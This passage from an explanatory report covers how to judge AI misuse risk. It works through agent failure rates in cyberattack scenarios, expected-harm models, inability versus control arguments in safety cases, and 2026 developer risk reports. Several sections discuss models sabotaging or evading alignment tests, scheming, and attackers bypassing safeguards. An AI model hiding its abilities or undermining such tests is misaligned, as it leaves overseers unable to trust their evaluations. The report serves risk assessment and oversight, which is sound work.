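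| Failed runs that are final | 50% | 100%: 8.3%, 82% | 25%: 26%, 99.8% |
| Price of a run | $100 | $200: 15%, 96% | $50: 15%, 96% |

The agent's mistake rate matters most because its effect compounds over 32 steps. Halving that rate triples the chance of breaking into the single organisation, while halving the share of final failures less than doubles that chance. Against 20 organisations, the misuser still has an 82% chance of breaking into at least one, even if every failed run is detected.

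The 15% also depends on every run starting at step one. If the agent could resume from its last correct step after any failure that was not final, the figure would rise to 28%.

### A single irreversible act

In the third case, the misuser has one chance to do something that nobody can undo. There is one necessary step that neither the agent nor the misuser can do. Together they have a 20% chance of getting everything else right, but their overall chance of success is 0 × 0.2, or zero.

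The zero is an estimate. If the agent failed all 50 of an evaluator's tries at the step, the 95% upper bound on its success rate there is 5.8%. At that rate, a misuser who can try the step only once, during the act itself, has a 1.2% chance of succeeding overall. If the misuser can practise the step 50 times in advance and keep a result that works, the chance of getting past it rises to 95% and the overall chance to 19%. Recruiting somebody who can do the step would similarly raise the overall chance to 20%. An assessor should therefore find out whether the misuser can rehearse the step before relying on the zero.

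| | Flaws in copied software | Monitored organisation | Irreversible act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | Random slips | Random slips | Systematic deficit at one step |
| Price of retries | $500 per success | About $185 per target, until success or a final failure | No price, because retries do not help |
| Human correction | Not needed | Fixes a quarter of failed steps | Nobody available can do the blocked step |
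| Final failures | None | Half of failed runs | Any failure in the act itself |
| Verdict | Almost no protection | Substantial for one organisation, very little if any of 20 will do | Strong against this misuser, for now |
| What would overturn it | Evidence that no available model can find a flaw in the program the misuser needs | For one organisation, an agent that makes half as many mistakes; for 20, frequent arrests | A new model, a better tool, a recruit or a way to rehearse the step |

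### From a chance of success to expected harm

These cases each concern one misuser. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how many misusers there are, how often they try and how much damage they do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combined these factors in models of nine kinds of cyberattack. The project came from the research organisation SaferAI and appeared in December 2025. Each model uses the same formula:

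expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

Their worked example is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people, without meaningful help from AI. They estimated that there are 10 such groups, that each makes 200 attempts a year, that each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and that each success causes about $0.8 million of damage. That gives about $102 million of damage a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at nine stages of an attack, which range from 50% to 90%.

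In this formula, a low success rate reduces harm only if attackers do not make up for it with more attempts. If agents succeeded 1% of the time but let each group make 2,000 attempts a year, the expected harm would rise to $160 million.

Murray and colleagues took their estimates for the world without AI from published reports on cybercrime and had an expert review each model. These figures are rough. The researchers estimated a limit of about 150 attempts a year from the groups' staff time and 350 from their past successes, and settled on 200.

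To estimate the effect of AI, nine cybersecurity experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. The experts answered separately, discussed their reasons and then answered again. This took so much expert time that it covered only the ransomware example. For the other eight kinds of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by simulating five experts. In the ransomware example, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

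With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware example ran from $8.8 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, a factor of about 200. The human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the risk models to compare risks and set priorities. They left out any improvement in defences and assumed that attackers could get past an AI model's safeguards.

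Two features probably make the estimates too low for agents that fail at random. The benchmark scores count only tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, so they leave out what it could do with retries. The simulated experts also raised the most likely number of attempts per group only from 200 to 215. The limit of 150 assumed that an attempt takes one person about five days, so an agent that cut this to one day would let the same group make 750 attempts.

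Expected harm needs special care when one success would be catastrophic. For the irreversible act, the formula gives zero however large the damage, but only if the assessor is right that the misuser has no way past the blocked step. If there is a 5% chance that the assessor is wrong, and the act would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $100 million, about as much as a year of the ransomware attacks.

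### The inability argument in safety cases

A developer who says that a model is safe because it cannot do the harm is making an *inability argument*. Such arguments usually form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) compares the model to a robber who will not steal a diamond because he is an infant. The claim has to hold even if the developer publishes the model and removes every restriction, and it depends on several others:

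- The model fails at test tasks that anyone able to cause the harm could do.
- It still fails after extra training meant to teach it those tasks.
- It will go on failing throughout the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers.
- The testers are about as good as real misusers at finding ways to cause harm.

*Safety Cases* rated this kind of argument as practical and potentially strong, but expected it to stop working as AI improved. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

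In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketched a safety case that divided the claim into capability "red lines" that a model must not cross. A month later, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out a full version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They defined inability as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", and distinguished it from a control argument, that the model cannot do X with the existing safeguards in place. They observed that developers at the time relied largely on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly.

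The argument fails when the agent searches copied software for flaws, because the agent can do that task. A developer who set the limit as an average success rate might not notice this, since a 2% success rate looks like inability. The developer would notice it with a limit on the cost per success.

In the monitored organisation, the defenders provide the protection, so an inability argument would wrongly attribute it to the model's limitations. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar problem. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, concluded that this was a control argument, because it assumed oversight of the kind Google has internally. A customer who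 buys the model does not get that oversight. Similarly, the 15% chance of breaking into a monitored organisation cannot be used to estimate the chance of breaking into an unmonitored one.

The inability argument applies to the irreversible act only if the person misusing the agent can neither do the blocked step nor find someone who can. Goemans and colleagues therefore start from a specific attacker, method and target. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also includes a checklist item on whether developers have allowed for changes in attackers' abilities.

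The weakest supporting claim is that the model will keep failing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that developers are actively trying to build many of the abilities that the model must lack for the argument to hold.

### How developers' reports used it in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic used unreliability as an argument for safety. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model could not undermine the company's tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The first heading under that claim is "Limited reliability on complex tasks". Anthropic's wider risk report that month made the same claim under the same heading.

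Unreliability is a stronger argument for safety here, where the danger is the model itself, than it is when the danger is a person misusing the model. A model that is hiding something has to succeed in every test. If it had a 95% chance of success in each of 50 independent tests, it would succeed in all of them only 8% of the time. A slip helps only if the developer recognises it and acts on it.

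The wider report also put the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development at "very low", but METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this.

By August, Anthropic had an internal model, which it called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was also less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Once every new model passes a test, the test can't be used to show that a model lacks an ability.

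Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the case of the irreversible act, a model that made the other steps much easier might have crossed the old threshold, but only one that could do the blocked step would clearly cross the new one. A model can therefore stay below a threshold because the wording changed, so an assessor needs to know which wording a verdict refers to.

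These reports have moved away from simply claiming that a model is unable to cause harm. Anthropic called its 2025 pilot a "risk report" because it described the risk as Anthropic saw it and did not argue that the risk had reached a predetermined level. For each threat, the August report covers what the models can do, how they behave, what protections exist and how much risk remains, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

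In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave up the inability argument for GPT-6 Astra when it could no longer rule out the Critical level. In biology, the argument can still be made for the most demanding harms, since Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 was still below its higher threshold. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems. That seems right for general claims about a model, but a narrower claim, about one harm and one kind of misuser over a few months, can still be sound.

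### What to write down

An assessor should record the judgement in enough detail for somebody else to tell when it no longer holds:

- **Harm and misuser:** what counts as success, how many targets would do, and how much skill, money and time the misuser has.
- **Agent:** the exact model version, the harness and tools, and whether the safeguards were on.
- **Tests:** the number of runs per task, the budget for each run, the checker, and the step at which each failed run ended.
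- **Human help:** which steps a person corrected, how long it took and what skill it required.
- **Defences:** who would notice a failure, how quickly they would act, and what evidence supports the value of d.
- **Result:** the chance of success or the cost per success, with its range, and the input that affects it most.
- **Expiry:** the date on which the judgement lapses, and the events that end it sooner.

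Barrett and colleagues give an example of the last item, for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its software. Their safety claim is valid for three months. If the company switches to a new version of the model, the agent can no longer add code to the product until the company has revalidated the agent. They acknowledge that growth in capability within the three months challenges their case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers also justify how long a case is valid and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

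An assessor can work out an expiry date from two judgements. Let m be the chance that the deficit ends in any given month, and a the largest acceptable chance that it has ended before the next test. The judgement should then last no longer than

months = ln(1 − a)/ln(1 − m)

If m is 10% and a is 20%, the judgement expires after about two months. After three months, there would be a 27% chance that the protection had gone. If m is 5% instead, the judgement can last a little over four months. m is uncertain, and the speed with which models overtook AISI's cyber ranges in 2026 is a reason not to set it low. A finding of almost no protection, as for the flaws in copied software, hardly needs an expiry date, because agents are unlikely to get worse or more expensive.

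Some events should force a new test before that date:

| Event | What it can change | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Success at every step, including blocked ones | Test the blocked steps first, then whole runs |
| Cheaper compute | The number and length of runs a misuser can afford | Recalculate prices and rerun tasks that failed at the budget limit |
| A better harness or better tools | Success with the same model | Rerun the unsolved tasks |
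| An open-weight release with similar abilities | Refusals, monitoring and account bans by the provider | Recalculate without those protections |
| New defences, or the loss of old ones | The share of failures that are final | Repeat the test with defenders |
| An incident or new evidence about misusers | The skills, targets and methods assumed | Repeat the search for blocked and dangerous steps |

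What a developer can do when a judgement fails also depends on how it released the model. Goemans and colleagues want each safety case to come with a procedure for revising it when circumstances change, and another for taking the model offline quickly if the case fails. A developer can't take an open-weight model offline after release, so it has to judge beforehand whether the deficit would persist despite further training and better tools for as long as anyone might use the model.
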